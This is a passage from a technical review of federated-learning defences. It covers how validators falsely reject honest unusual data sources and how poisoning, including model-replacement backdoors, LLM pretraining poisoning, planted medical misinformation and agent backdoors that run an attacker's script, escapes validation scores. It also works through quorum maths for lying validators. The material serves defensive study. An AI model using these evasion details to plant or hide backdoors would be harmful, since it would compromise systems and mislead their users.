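*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the honest updates that different defences reject. It studies a form of federated learning that aims for fairness by giving more influence to nodes whose data the shared model handles badly. Each node multiplies its update by its loss, so the nodes that most need help send larger updates. A defence that rejects large updates may therefore reject these nodes.

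Each round had ten honest and four malicious nodes. The table covers the 20% of honest updates with the highest loss, with results averaged over seven attacks. The ranges are for three image datasets and one dataset of news articles.

| Defence | What it checks | High-loss honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | Size | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA | Fit with a mixture of classes | 0–6% | 14–37% |
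| FUSE | Size and fit with a mixture of classes | 0–10% | 86–100% |

H-nobs rejected between 70 and 92 per cent of the high-loss honest updates under the attack that affected it most. BOBA spared the nodes that sent such updates, mainly because it rejected very few updates overall. All three defences examine updates instead of validation scores, but a detector that uses validation scores could flag the same nodes if its validation set resembles the majority's data.

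The harm from rejecting honest updates may not show up in overall accuracy. FUSE rejects a fixed number of updates per round. When Sun and colleagues kept that number at four but reduced the attackers from four to zero, the model remained about as accurate. In the worst case, however, the honest nodes kept 61 per cent of their intended influence, down from 84 per cent.

*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that fairness for rare classes of network traffic collapsed when the server used the median. Every node in that experiment had a similar mix of data, and the paper predicts that the problem will be worse when the mixes differ.

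### Scores for each class

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, combined scores for individual classes with flexible weights. The server measures the loss of every local model on each class, using its own validation set. It then calculates a score for each class and adds them up:

class score = B × 3 × (average loss of all nodes − this node's loss)/D + 9

D measures how much the losses vary. B gives extra importance to classes on which the models do badly. For each class, B is the average loss on that class divided by the average loss on all classes, raised to a power, with a minimum value of 1. The power starts at 3, and in each round the server tries a few other values and keeps the one that gives the lowest validation loss. The total score determines the node's weight in the average.

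Suppose the average loss on E's rare disease is twice the average over all diseases, so B is 2³ = 8. E's loss on this disease is better than average by 2D, which gives 8 × 3 × 2 + 9 = 57. On each of the other nine diseases, where B is 1, E's loss is worse than average by half of D, which gives 7.5. E's total is 124.5, compared with 90 for a hospital that is average on everything, so E gets 38 per cent more weight. A ruined model that is worse by 4D on every disease gets a negative total, and FedVal gives it no weight. (The experiments also add a similar term for overall loss.)

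#### What happened to minority data

In one test, 70 per cent of the nodes had no examples of two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With most methods, the shared model's accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero. With FedVal, the model learned to recognise them. Fang and colleagues' loss-based rejection partly succeeded. It probably rejected some of the nodes that lacked the two classes, because their models did badly on a validation set that included those classes.

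On FEMNIST, where each digit has about four times as many examples as each letter, FedVal reached 53 per cent accuracy on lowercase letters, compared with 32 per cent for plain averaging. The two methods did about equally well on the more common characters. In a test of predicting income from census data, Valadi and colleagues added a score for each demographic group. This raised recall, the share of positive cases the model finds, from 19 to 50 per cent for under-represented groups.

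When 10 per cent of the nodes were malicious, FedVal and loss-based rejection both removed all the noticeably harmful updates on FEMNIST. But loss-based rejection always discarded 40 per cent of the nodes, so it also removed many honest ones. It ended with lower accuracy than FedVal, though this may be partly because its validation set had the same mix of characters as the training data, while FedVal's was balanced.

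#### What class scores require

The validation set needs enough examples of every class that matters. If only ten of its 1,000 X-rays show the rare disease, E's 30-point gain means three more correct answers, with a standard error of at least 14 points. With 100 such X-rays, the standard error could fall to about 5 points.

FedVal needed fewer validation examples because the attacks in its tests did a lot of damage. One image per class was enough against an untargeted attack, and about eight per class were enough against nodes that labelled horses as deer. Weaker attacks may require more images.

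FedVal also compares each node with an average that attackers can influence. One malicious node could submit a very poor model to make the others look better. Valadi and colleagues considered this mostly irrelevant to classification because the loss is limited, but cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit.

#### Allowing for an unusual mix of classes

FUSE tests whether an unusual mix of classes could explain an update. The server uses 20 trusted examples per class to calculate the update that each class would produce alone. It then finds the combination of these updates, with no negative amounts, that is closest to the one the node sent. If an honest hospital has 90 per cent rare cases and 10 per cent pneumonia, its update should be close to a 90:10 combination. An attacker's update is often far from even the closest combination.

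This assumes that each disease looks the same in every hospital, so pneumonia in children could still cause a false alarm. Attackers can also imitate a plausible mixture. One attack designed to do so reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4 to 65.6 per cent.

On the news articles, FUSE missed every malicious update under one of the seven attacks. It also rejected 68 per cent of the high-loss honest updates under one attack, almost certainly the same one, because it filled its fixed quota of rejections with honest updates instead.

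### Validators with similar data

Another children's hospital can judge a children's hospital's update better than a validator with only adult patients can. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this idea by assigning each class to nodes with enough examples of it.

A matched trusted set can require a lot of data. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) studied honest outliers in a network of 100 nodes, each with about 600 images of handwritten digits. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 trusted images at the server to match the paper's method.

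A source with unusual data also has few similar validators. If only two of ten hospitals treat children, each has just one suitable validator, and no majority can outvote that validator if it is wrong. The two hospitals may also share a fault, such as an error in a labelling program from the same supplier, and would then approve each other's errors.

### Lower weights instead of exclusion

As with performance weighting, lowering an honest hospital's weight after a false alarm keeps its data in training, but how much this helps depends on how the server sets the weights. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) describes two other methods that use loss. FedASL gives more weight to nodes whose losses are close to the median, and FedNolowe to nodes with lower losses. Both implicitly assume that unreliable nodes are a minority,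 and either could repeatedly reduce the influence of a hospital with difficult cases.

The drawback is that a poisoned source also keeps some influence. In RECESS, a node's weight is proportional to e^T, where T is its trust score. The server excludes a node when its score reaches zero, so a node with a score of 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that is about to be excluded.

### Evidence over several rounds

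Waiting for several bad rounds before flagging a source helps when the cause is temporary, such as early instability. It doesn't help a children's hospital if the server keeps judging it against the same adult patients. RECESS and KeTS avoid this problem by comparing each node with its own earlier behaviour. Neither uses validation scores, but a validator could likewise compare a hospital's scores with its earlier ones.

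In RECESS, the server sends a node a slightly altered copy of the node's own last update, presented as the group's combined update. An honest node should keep moving the model towards its own data, however unusual they are. An attacker who recalculates a harmful update each round should change direction more. The server measures:

abnormality = −(cosine similarity between the test update and the reply)/(size of the reply)

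Cosine similarity is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server subtracts a tenth of the abnormality from each node's trust score, which starts at 1. When 20 per cent of the nodes were malicious, accuracy on FEMNIST stayed between 0.77 and 0.81 under five attacks, whether or not the attackers could see the honest updates.

However, training does not advance during a test round. The formula is also flawed because a source that replies in the opposite direction loses only a tenth as much trust if its reply is ten times larger, although the larger reply could do more damage.

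Each round, the KeTS server measures how far a node's latest update differs from its previous one in direction or size, and subtracts a tenth of that distance from the node's trust score. Without an attack, KeTS reached 83.67 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 83.77 per cent for plain averaging, so false alarms reduced accuracy very little in this test.

Longer training could change that, because trust scores in KeTS never rise. An honest node with a distance of 0.1 per round would reach zero after 100 rounds, and the tests lasted only 50. The server also sets a node's trust to zero immediately if its update points more than 90 degrees away from its previous one. A hospital with a new group of patients might trigger this rule. A hospital that has just repaired a fault might too, since attackers in one test lost all their trust as soon as they stopped poisoning and began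 training honestly.

Gangwal and colleagues also acknowledged that flipped labels appear benign under KeTS, because a node with the same wrong labels in every round behaves consistently. Comparing a node with its own past therefore protects unusual honest sources but misses some mislabelled ones.

### Follow-up at the flagged site

Someone at the hospital can check things that can't be learned from any score, as the researchers who investigated Site 48 found. It makes sense to start with easy checks, such as the software version, label codes, image processing and any recent change in patients. A doctor can then reread a random sample.

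If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, a sample of ten cases has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one wrong label. If 5 per cent are wrong, the sample needs 45 cases for a 90 per cent chance. Honest hospitals also make occasional labelling errors, so a single mistake does not confirm the alarm. A flagged hospital can remain in training with a lower weight during the check if its updates are not doing serious damage.

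Follow-up takes staff time and is realistic for ten hospitals, but not for millions of phones.

### The case for leaving suspects in

Excluding a source helps only if its update does more harm than losing its honest data would. Several studies suggest that averaging often keeps the harm from bad data small.

In *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on handwritten digits with 50 nodes and no defence. They altered 90 per cent of the 9s to look almost exactly like 4s but kept the label "9". The table gives F1 scores for training with a server.

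| Location of the altered images | F1 for 4s | F1 for 9s |
|---|---|---|
| None altered | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| All at one node | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Spread over 45 nodes | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| All data pooled in one place | 0.84 | 0.83 |

One bad node did little damage even though it held most of the 9s, because its data gave it only about a tenth of the weight in the average. In this case, federated training did better than ordinary training on the pooled data. Peer-to-peer training followed the same pattern with slightly lower scores, even though the bad node was the best connected in the network.

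When the altered images were spread over 45 nodes, performance dropped severely on two digits but much less overall. In the peer-to-peer version, accuracy fell by at most 10 points, while the F1 score for 4s fell by about 35. Sabella and colleagues did not test whether excluding the bad nodes would have helped.

*BRFID* (2026) found a similar contrast with three nodes that detected network intrusions. One node flipped 60 per cent of its labels, and its own accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, but the joint model remained stable. This was a single simulation, and the joint model was built by combining decision trees instead of averaging parameters. It shows that a local model's accuracy can fall enough to justify an alarm even when the joint model doesn't need protection.

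#### Why averaging can beat robust rules

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains when this happens. It assumes that poisoned nodes have wrong labels but otherwise train honestly. Wrong labels can change an update only by a limited amount, whereas an attacker who writes the update directly can change it by any amount.

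Suppose nine honest hospitals each return a value for one parameter. Eight return 0, and the ninth, which treats a rare disease, returns 10, so the average of the nine is 1.11. A tenth hospital has wrong labels and returns −5.

- Plain averaging gives 0.5, which is 0.61 away from the honest average.
- The trimmed mean drops 10 and −5 and gives 0, which is 1.11 away.

The trimmed mean does worse than plain averaging because it removes the rare-disease hospital along with the mislabelled one. If the tenth hospital returns −50 instead, plain averaging gives −4 and the trimmed mean still gives 0, so the trimmed mean does much better.

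The general result uses three quantities: δ is the share of nodes that are poisoned, ξ is the largest distance between an honest node's gradient and the honest average, and A is the largest such distance for a poisoned node. The error that remains after long training is at most on the order of:

- δ²A² for plain averaging
- δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean

If poisoned nodes are no more unusual than the most unusual honest ones, A is about the same size as ξ or smaller. Plain averaging then has the smaller bound, and the gap grows with the share of poisoned nodes. At δ = 0.4, the factor 1/(1 − 2δ)² is 25. Peng and colleagues also proved that, in this case, a method that can't tell which nodes are poisoned can improve on plain averaging by at most a constant factor.

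The experiments used ten nodes, one of them with flipped labels. When each node held a single class, plain averaging was the most accurate rule, although every rule did worse than training without an attack. When nodes had similar data, plain averaging was clearly worse than the alternatives in the simplest model and about as good in larger ones. When their data differed moderately, more selective rules were usually among the most accurate.

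#### In peer-to-peer networks

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended the argument to networks without a server. When nodes' data differ greatly, a weighted average can beat robust rules in three situations:

- The share of poisoned nodes in the whole network is smaller than the share some honest node sees among its neighbours.
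- The honest nodes would be cut off from one another without the poisoned ones.
- The honest nodes have few connections to one another, and some have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

Suppose ten hospitals form a chain and the fifth has wrong labels. If its neighbours reject everything it sends, hospitals 1 to 4 can no longer learn from hospitals 6 to 10. With averaging, the fifth hospital still passes on what it has learned from both sides. In experiments with such a chain, averaging was the most accurate rule when each node held different classes. When nodes had similar data, all the rules did well in the chain, but robust rules did better than averaging in a network where one of an honest node's few neighbours could be poisoned.

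#### When exclusion still pays

Plain averaging is a poor choice if an attacker can write the update directly. One such attack on FEMNIST reduced its accuracy to 0.22, while RECESS kept accuracy at 0.80. Exclusion can also protect rare classes instead of harming them. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports an attack that left plain averaging with an F1 score of 0.03 on the minority class. Robust aggregation raised the score to 0.39, still well below the 0.72 achieved without an attack. Adding noise for privacy reduced the robust aggregation score to 0.12.

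Neither study by Peng and colleagues tested a server with trusted validation data, which can help distinguish a hospital with wrong labels from one with unusual data. With such data, the method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* significantly outperformed plain averaging on three image collections, including when the attackers only flipped labels. The argument for keeping suspected sources in training is therefore strongest when the sources' data differ greatly, the suspected fault is limited to labels, and nobody has validation data that represent the unusual sources.

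## Poisoning that leaves validation scores intact

Validation scores can be bad for honest sources and good for poisoned ones. A validation score is an average over ordinary examples. An attacker who wants to change the model's answers in only a few cases has no reason to make the model worse in the others, so the average may barely change.

### How often the trigger appears

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor that makes the ten hospitals' pneumonia model classify every patient with a certain type of pacemaker as healthy. The trigger is the pacemaker, which is visible on X-rays. If the pacemaker appears in a share p of the validation X-rays and the backdoor has no effect on the others, accuracy can fall by at most p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the drop is at most 0.01 percentage points.

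The validation set may not contain the trigger. If the trigger is a pacemaker that appears in a fraction p of X-rays, the chance that a random sample of n X-rays includes at least one with a pacemaker is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Validation examples | Trigger in 1 in 1,000 | Trigger in 1 in 10,000 | Trigger in 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
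| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

One X-ray with the pacemaker isn't enough to raise an alarm, because a single extra error is well within ordinary variation. Detecting a drop of 0.01 percentage points takes about 34 million examples by the earlier sample-size formula, if the two versions of the model differ in correctness on 4 per cent of examples. Even if they differed only on X-rays with the pacemaker, detecting the drop would take about 86,000 examples.

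Loss can rise by more than p because a confident wrong answer can carry a large penalty. If the backdoor adds 10 to the loss on each X-ray with the pacemaker, the average loss rises by 0.001. If the change in loss on other X-rays has a standard deviation of 0.08, as in the earlier example, detection takes about 140,000 examples, which is far fewer than accuracy requires but still more than most hospitals could label.

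These figures apply to triggers that occur naturally. If the trigger is an artificial mark that no clean example contains, p is zero. More validation data of the same kind then won't help, unless the backdoor also affects the model's behavior on ordinary examples.

### Good data with a little poison

An average also allows good data to make up for bad data from the same source. Suppose hospital G has thousands of correctly labelled X-rays and a few poisoned ones. Its update raises accuracy on ordinary X-rays by 1 point. On X-rays with the pacemaker, accuracy falls from 90 per cent to zero. If the pacemaker appears in 1 in 10,000 validation X-rays, overall accuracy changes by:

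0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 90 = 0.991 points

An honest hospital with fewer X-rays might add only 0.5 points, so G would rank above it. Zeno would keep G's update before the honest hospital's, and Gauntlet would pay G more. The score correctly reflects that G improves the model on average, but it combines a large benefit and a small, dangerous change in one number.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) showed that a language model can learn both useful and harmful behaviour from small parts of the same training data. They made ten changes to the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, together affecting 1.8 per cent of its 210 billion tokens. One change added mathematics problems, which made the model significantly better at solving them. Another added poisoned text, about 0.1 per cent of the total, which taught the model to repeat much more of its prompt when a trigger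 string appeared. The model's overall performance barely changed. If one source had supplied both the mathematics and the poison, a validator testing mathematics would have rated that source highly.

### Model replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed this weakness early in the history of federated learning. It introduced model replacement, in which a malicious node trains a model that does well on both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The node then scales up its update, as in the earlier example with ten hospitals, so that the average is close to its own model. The shared model therefore has both the backdoor and good accuracy on the ordinary task.

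One test used CIFAR-10 photographs and 100 nodes, ten of which contributed to each round. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify certain cars as birds. The dataset contains only 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of striped walls. A random sample of 1,000 images has about a 20 per cent chance of including a car in front of a striped wall.

A single malicious node attacking in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent. The rate then declined gradually, while accuracy on the ordinary task was unaffected. Poisoning only the node's training data, without scaling up the update, failed in this setting. With repeated attacks, an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the nodes and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent and only poisoned data. This supports the conjecture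 from Avent and colleagues that manipulating updates is the stronger attack.

In another test, the model predicted the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a chosen word after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted ten such backdoors at once, each worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary held-out posts fell by less than 1 per cent, which was negligible compared with its normal fluctuations.

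#### Testing the local models instead

A scaled-up model may do badly before the server averages it with the others, so the server could try to catch it by testing each local model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined this defence on CIFAR-10, starting with a shared model that was already 91 per cent accurate. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model that was 10 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. These participants had small datasets with different mixes of classes, and a high learning rate made their models worse. Rejecting every such model would have left the shared model with poor accuracy.

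In the word-prediction test, an attacker who controlled five nodes in the same round could also keep each malicious model's accuracy normal. Testing local models can therefore flag many honest nodes and still miss the attacker.

#### When a backdoor does lower the score

Backdoors are easier to notice early in training. *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment* (2022) found that planting one then usually causes a sudden drop in ordinary accuracy, followed by a gradual recovery. The drop is not a dependable warning, because the study's new attack made it smaller in most cases.

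Timing also favours the attacker, because the backdoors that are easiest to detect are often early ones that would have disappeared anyway. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the model soon forgot backdoors planted in very early rounds, while those planted near the end of training tended to last.

### Poisoned text in language models

Recent studies of language models have measured how little poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. The models were trained centrally rather than on federated nodes, but the results also matter for a validator who judges sources by scores on ordinary text.

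#### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally trained on much more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

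The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest model. If one source had supplied 1 per cent of that text, including all the poisoned documents, only 0.016 per cent of its contribution would have been poisoned.

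In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and measured its ordinary behaviour. The poisoned model did not switch languages without the trigger. Its accuracy on eight standard tests changed by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points. The largest change was on the logic test LogiQA, where their own score for the clean model differed from the published one by 1.5 points. A validator could not have distinguished changes this small from ordinary differences in testing.

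Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switch backdoor, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

#### False medical claims

Poisoning can also work without a trigger, by teaching a model false claims about one subject. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a language model's training data with medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 per cent while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. NYU Langone, the research team's institution, describes the experiment as a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, and reports that common medical tests also failed to identify the poisoned models.

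A compromised source could get a similar result by editing its model directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1 per cent of a model's parameters to insert false biomedical facts. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

#### Agents that run an attacker's command

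*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are language models that can act, in this case by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script the attacker had chosen.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, first by imitating good answers, then by learning from human preferences, and finally by practising on tasks that a program could check. They tried two triggers, a rare string of characters and an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

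| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, with a rate of 0.0 per cent on a standard set of command-line tasks and at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on other clean prompts. Before the agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, and an unpoisoned model averaged 58.3 per cent. After it, the poisoned models chose the right program for 67.2 per cent of the command-line tasks, compared with 64.6 per cent for the unpoisoned agent. These scores would have given a validator no reason to suspect the poisoned models.

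This backdoor survived clean training that removed the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it generally needed more poisoned data. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the training text, the rare string triggered the backdoor on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. The number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish may therefore be a poor guide to the number needed for other backdoors.

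### Small harms that add up

Untargeted poisoning can also escape detection if each contribution does only a little damage. Suppose a validator tests the shared model on 1,000 X-rays, and each round changes whether the model is right on 4 per cent of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the alarm goes off only if measured accuracy drops by about 1 point or more. A source that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points in every round would trigger it in only about 7 per cent of rounds, compared with 5 per cent for an honest source.

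After 50 rounds, the total damage could reach 5 points if honest training repaired none of it. A method that compares each model only with recent ones could still miss the damage, because each slightly worse model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Comparing versions 50 rounds apart is more sensitive. If only one of the two versions is right on 15 per cent of the X-rays, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 1.2 points, so a 5-point drop stands out. But accuracy normally rises during training. If it would have risen by 8 points without the poison, losing 5 points still leaves a rise of 3, and there is no drop to detect. The server could find the missing 5 points by training another model without the suspected source, but this takes an extra training run for each source it wants to check.

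Small effects can also combine within one dataset. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) designed an attack in which correctly labelled poisoned examples each do little harm alone but together change the model's answer for one chosen target. An attacker might want a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app, for example. Suciu and colleagues reported that the attack could bypass RONI, the spam-filter defence that tests one example at a time. This is evidence that harm to a single prediction can accumulate unnoticed, but it does not show how much general accuracy an attacker could remove this way.

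### What better validation can catch

#### Scores for each class

Scoring each class separately helps most when the poison affects a whole class, as in FLShield's test with automobiles relabelled as trucks, and much less when the trigger affects only part of one. If the affected examples make up a share p of the validation set and all belong to a class with share q, accuracy on that class can fall by at most p/q. Cars are a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the limit is ten times higher for accuracy on cars than for overall accuracy. But the 12 cars in front of striped walls are about 0.2 per cent of the cars, and detecting a drop of 0.2 percentage points would still take tens of thousands of car images.

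Scoring each class separately doesn't reveal a backdoor with an artificial trigger, because no class's validation examples contain the trigger. For language models, a validator could score medicine, law or programming separately, but a false claim about one drug might still not affect the answer to any validation question.

#### Validators with different data

Using several validators makes it more likely that at least one has an example containing the trigger, because together they hold more examples. If the trigger is a pacemaker that appears in 1 in 10,000 X-rays, one hospital with 1,000 random X-rays has a 10 per cent chance of holding at least one that shows it. Ten such hospitals have a 63 per cent chance between them.

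The benefit is greater when the trigger is concentrated in one place. Suppose most patients with the pacemaker go to one heart clinic, where it appears in 5 per cent of X-rays. Accuracy there could fall by almost 5 points, enough to raise a clear alarm in a test on 1,000 X-rays, while the other hospitals would notice nothing.

The server might still ignore the clinic. BaFFLe rejects a model only if several validators object, and SLVR discards the most extreme scores. These rules limit the influence of dishonest or mistaken validators, but they can also discount the only validator with relevant data. As a compromise, the server could investigate a large drop at one hospital without automatically rejecting the update.

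Keeping validation data private makes it harder for an attacker to predict the score. BaFFLe's validators caught many backdoors through their side effects on ordinary images. If a backdoor has no such effects, the model will score the same on private data as on public data when neither contains the trigger.

#### Tests for a suspected target

When an operator already knows of one suspicious error, targeted RONI (tRONI) can look for the examples that caused it. Suciu and colleagues developed this method for a known target, such as a harmless app that a malware detector wrongly blocked:

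1. Draw several small training sets, keeping only those that produce a detector with the right answer for the app.
2. Add one suspect training example to each set and train the detectors again.
3. Count how many of the new detectors get the app wrong, and reject the example if the share exceeds a cut-off.
4. Repeat the process with lower cut-offs to find examples with weaker effects.

If an example makes 8 of 20 detectors change from the right answer to the wrong one on the target, its effect on the target is 40 per cent. Its effect on 10,000 other apps might be too small for ordinary RONI to detect.

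The method requires a known error and its correct answer, so it is more useful for investigation than for routine screening. It can also miss examples that change the target only in combination, and Suciu and colleagues reported that their attack could bypass it.

A federated server cannot retrain on individual records, but it can measure the loss on the suspected target with and without each local model. Testing all of a source's data together should reveal some combinations of poisoned records that tRONI would miss. If several sources share the poison, removing one may not change the model's prediction for the target, as with hospitals G and H earlier.

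#### Tests for a suspected trigger

If the operator suspects a particular trigger, a few examples containing it may be enough to detect the backdoor. Suppose an unpoisoned model is right on 90 per cent of X-rays that show the pacemaker and a backdoored one is right on 10 per cent. Five such X-rays are almost always enough to tell the two models apart, as with the hospitals that reversed their labels. With randomly chosen validation data, even the most favourable assumption above required about 86,000 examples.

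Finding a backdoor by trying possible triggers requires a good guess. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoored models usually behaved normally when given a trigger that was similar but not identical to the real one. The file-path backdoor was easier to find by guessing, because it responded to the general pattern of the paths. After the first stage of agent training, it worked in the largest model on 92.0 per cent of prompts with new paths and 92.2 per cent of prompts with paths from the poisoned text.

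A test can also miss a backdoor if it is run too early. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors rarely worked immediately after the initial training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoors started working once later training on clean data taught the model that format. A validator who tested the model before this later training could therefore use the right trigger, find little wrong, and approve the poisoned source.

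Weak backdoors also take many attempts to detect. If a trigger works on only 1.4 per cent of prompts even when each is tried 32 times, testing 100 prompts this way has about a 24 per cent chance of missing the backdoor.

#### Tests for a suspected topic

For false medical claims, the operator may know the subject but not which claims an attacker planted. Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to NYU Langone, this check caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content in a simulation. About four in five of its flags were correct.

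The check can catch claims that standard tests miss, but it depends on what the database covers and does not identify the source of the misinformation. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends such checks alongside tests with adversarial misinformation, because good benchmark scores alone don't show that a medical model is safe.

### Which poison is visible where

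The table gives a rough estimate of how visible each type of poison is, assuming a reasonably large validation set.

| Type of poison | Average loss | Error in each class | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on many examples | High | High | Rarely needed |
| One class relabelled as another | Low | High | High |
| Backdoor with a natural trigger | Very low | Low | High if the test includes the trigger |
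| Backdoor with an artificial trigger | None without side effects | None without side effects | High with the right trigger, if the backdoor is already active |
| Changed answer for one chosen target | Very low | Very low | High if the target is known, lower if several sources share the poison |
| False claims about a narrow topic | Very low | Low unless the topic has its own score | High if the questions cover the claims |
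| Small general harm in every round | Low in one round, higher over many | Low in one round, higher over many | No specific target to test |
| A little targeted poison in good data | The score may improve | Depends on the poison | As high as for the same poison alone |

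## Validators that lie or hold bad data

Even a well-chosen test is useful only if the validator runs it on sound data and reports the result truthfully. When hospitals test one another's models, an attacker may be among the testers. Suppose hospital B has submitted a poisoned model and hospital A an honest one. The test can fail in four ways:

- Hospital F is working with B and reports that B's model is excellent.
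- F reports that A's model is poor, perhaps because A is a competitor.
- Hospital C reports truthfully, but its validation X-rays have wrong labels, as probably happened at Site 48. A's model may then score badly, or B's may score well.
- B learns enough about the validation X-rays to train a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere.

Limiting each validator's influence helps against both lies and wrong labels, but not against a model that fits the validation data.

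### Choosing the number of votes

In a voting scheme like BaFFLe's, the server rejects a model if at least q validators vote against it. Suppose m of the n validators are malicious, and a share r of the honest ones judge correctly. Malicious validators vote to reject clean models and accept poisoned ones.

A clean model gets m votes against it from malicious validators and (1 − r)(n − m) from honest validators who are mistaken. The quorum q must be higher than this total. A poisoned model gets only r(n − m) votes against it, so q must be no higher than that:

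m + (1 − r)(n − m) < q ≤ r(n − m)

With ten validators, one of them malicious, and r = 0.8, the limits are 2.8 and 7.2, so any quorum from 3 to 7 works. With four malicious validators, q would have to be above 5.2 and no higher than 4.8, so no quorum works. In general, a quorum can work only if the malicious share m/n is below 1 − 1/(2r).

| Share of honest validators who judge correctly | Quorums that work with one malicious validator in ten | Most malicious validators in ten that any quorum can withstand |
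|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2–9 | 4 |
| 90% | 2–8 | 4 |
| 80% | 3–7 | 3 |
| 70% | 4–6 | 2 |
| 60% | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | none | none |

Andreina and colleagues found that quorums of 5 to 7 worked well on CIFAR-10, which is within the range for r = 0.8. But the tests they describe had a malicious contributor and no lying validators, so they don't show how many liars these quorums can withstand.

By their own estimate, ten validators can include up to 3.33 malicious ones when half of the honest validators are wrong, but the table gives zero for that case. The difference arises because they derive the rule with ρ as the share of honest validators who are right, then apply it with ρ as the share who are wrong.

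Separating two kinds of mistake explains their figure. Let s be the share of honest validators who reject a poisoned model, and f the share who reject a clean one:

m + f(n − m) < q ≤ s(n − m)

If honest validators never reject a clean model (f = 0) and s = 0.5, m must be below 3.33, so the published estimate holds. But BaFFLe's false alarms show that honest validators sometimes do reject clean models. With the same s and f = 0.15, m must be below 2.6.

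The formula also treats r as exact, although the number of mistakes varies from round to round. The next table assumes a quorum of five out of ten validators and that each honest validator independently makes a mistake 20 per cent of the time.

| Malicious validators | Clean models rejected | Poisoned models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 42% | 15% |

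A quorum of six would swap the values in the last two columns. The formula allows a quorum of five with three malicious validators, but the server would still discard almost half of all clean rounds.

BaFFLe draws new validators each round, so a malicious group cannot keep control of the vote, but it can still gain control in some rounds by chance. If 10 of 100 nodes are malicious, a random panel of ten includes at least four of them in about 0.8 per cent of rounds.

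### Combining scores

A vote limits how much a lying validator can change the result, whereas a raw score may be of any size. Suppose five validators measure how much B's model lowers the loss and get −0.13, −0.14, −0.15, −0.16 and −0.17. The mean and the median are both −0.15, so the model is harmful. If the last validator reports 5 instead, the mean rises to 0.88, which makes the model look excellent, while the median only moves to −0.14.

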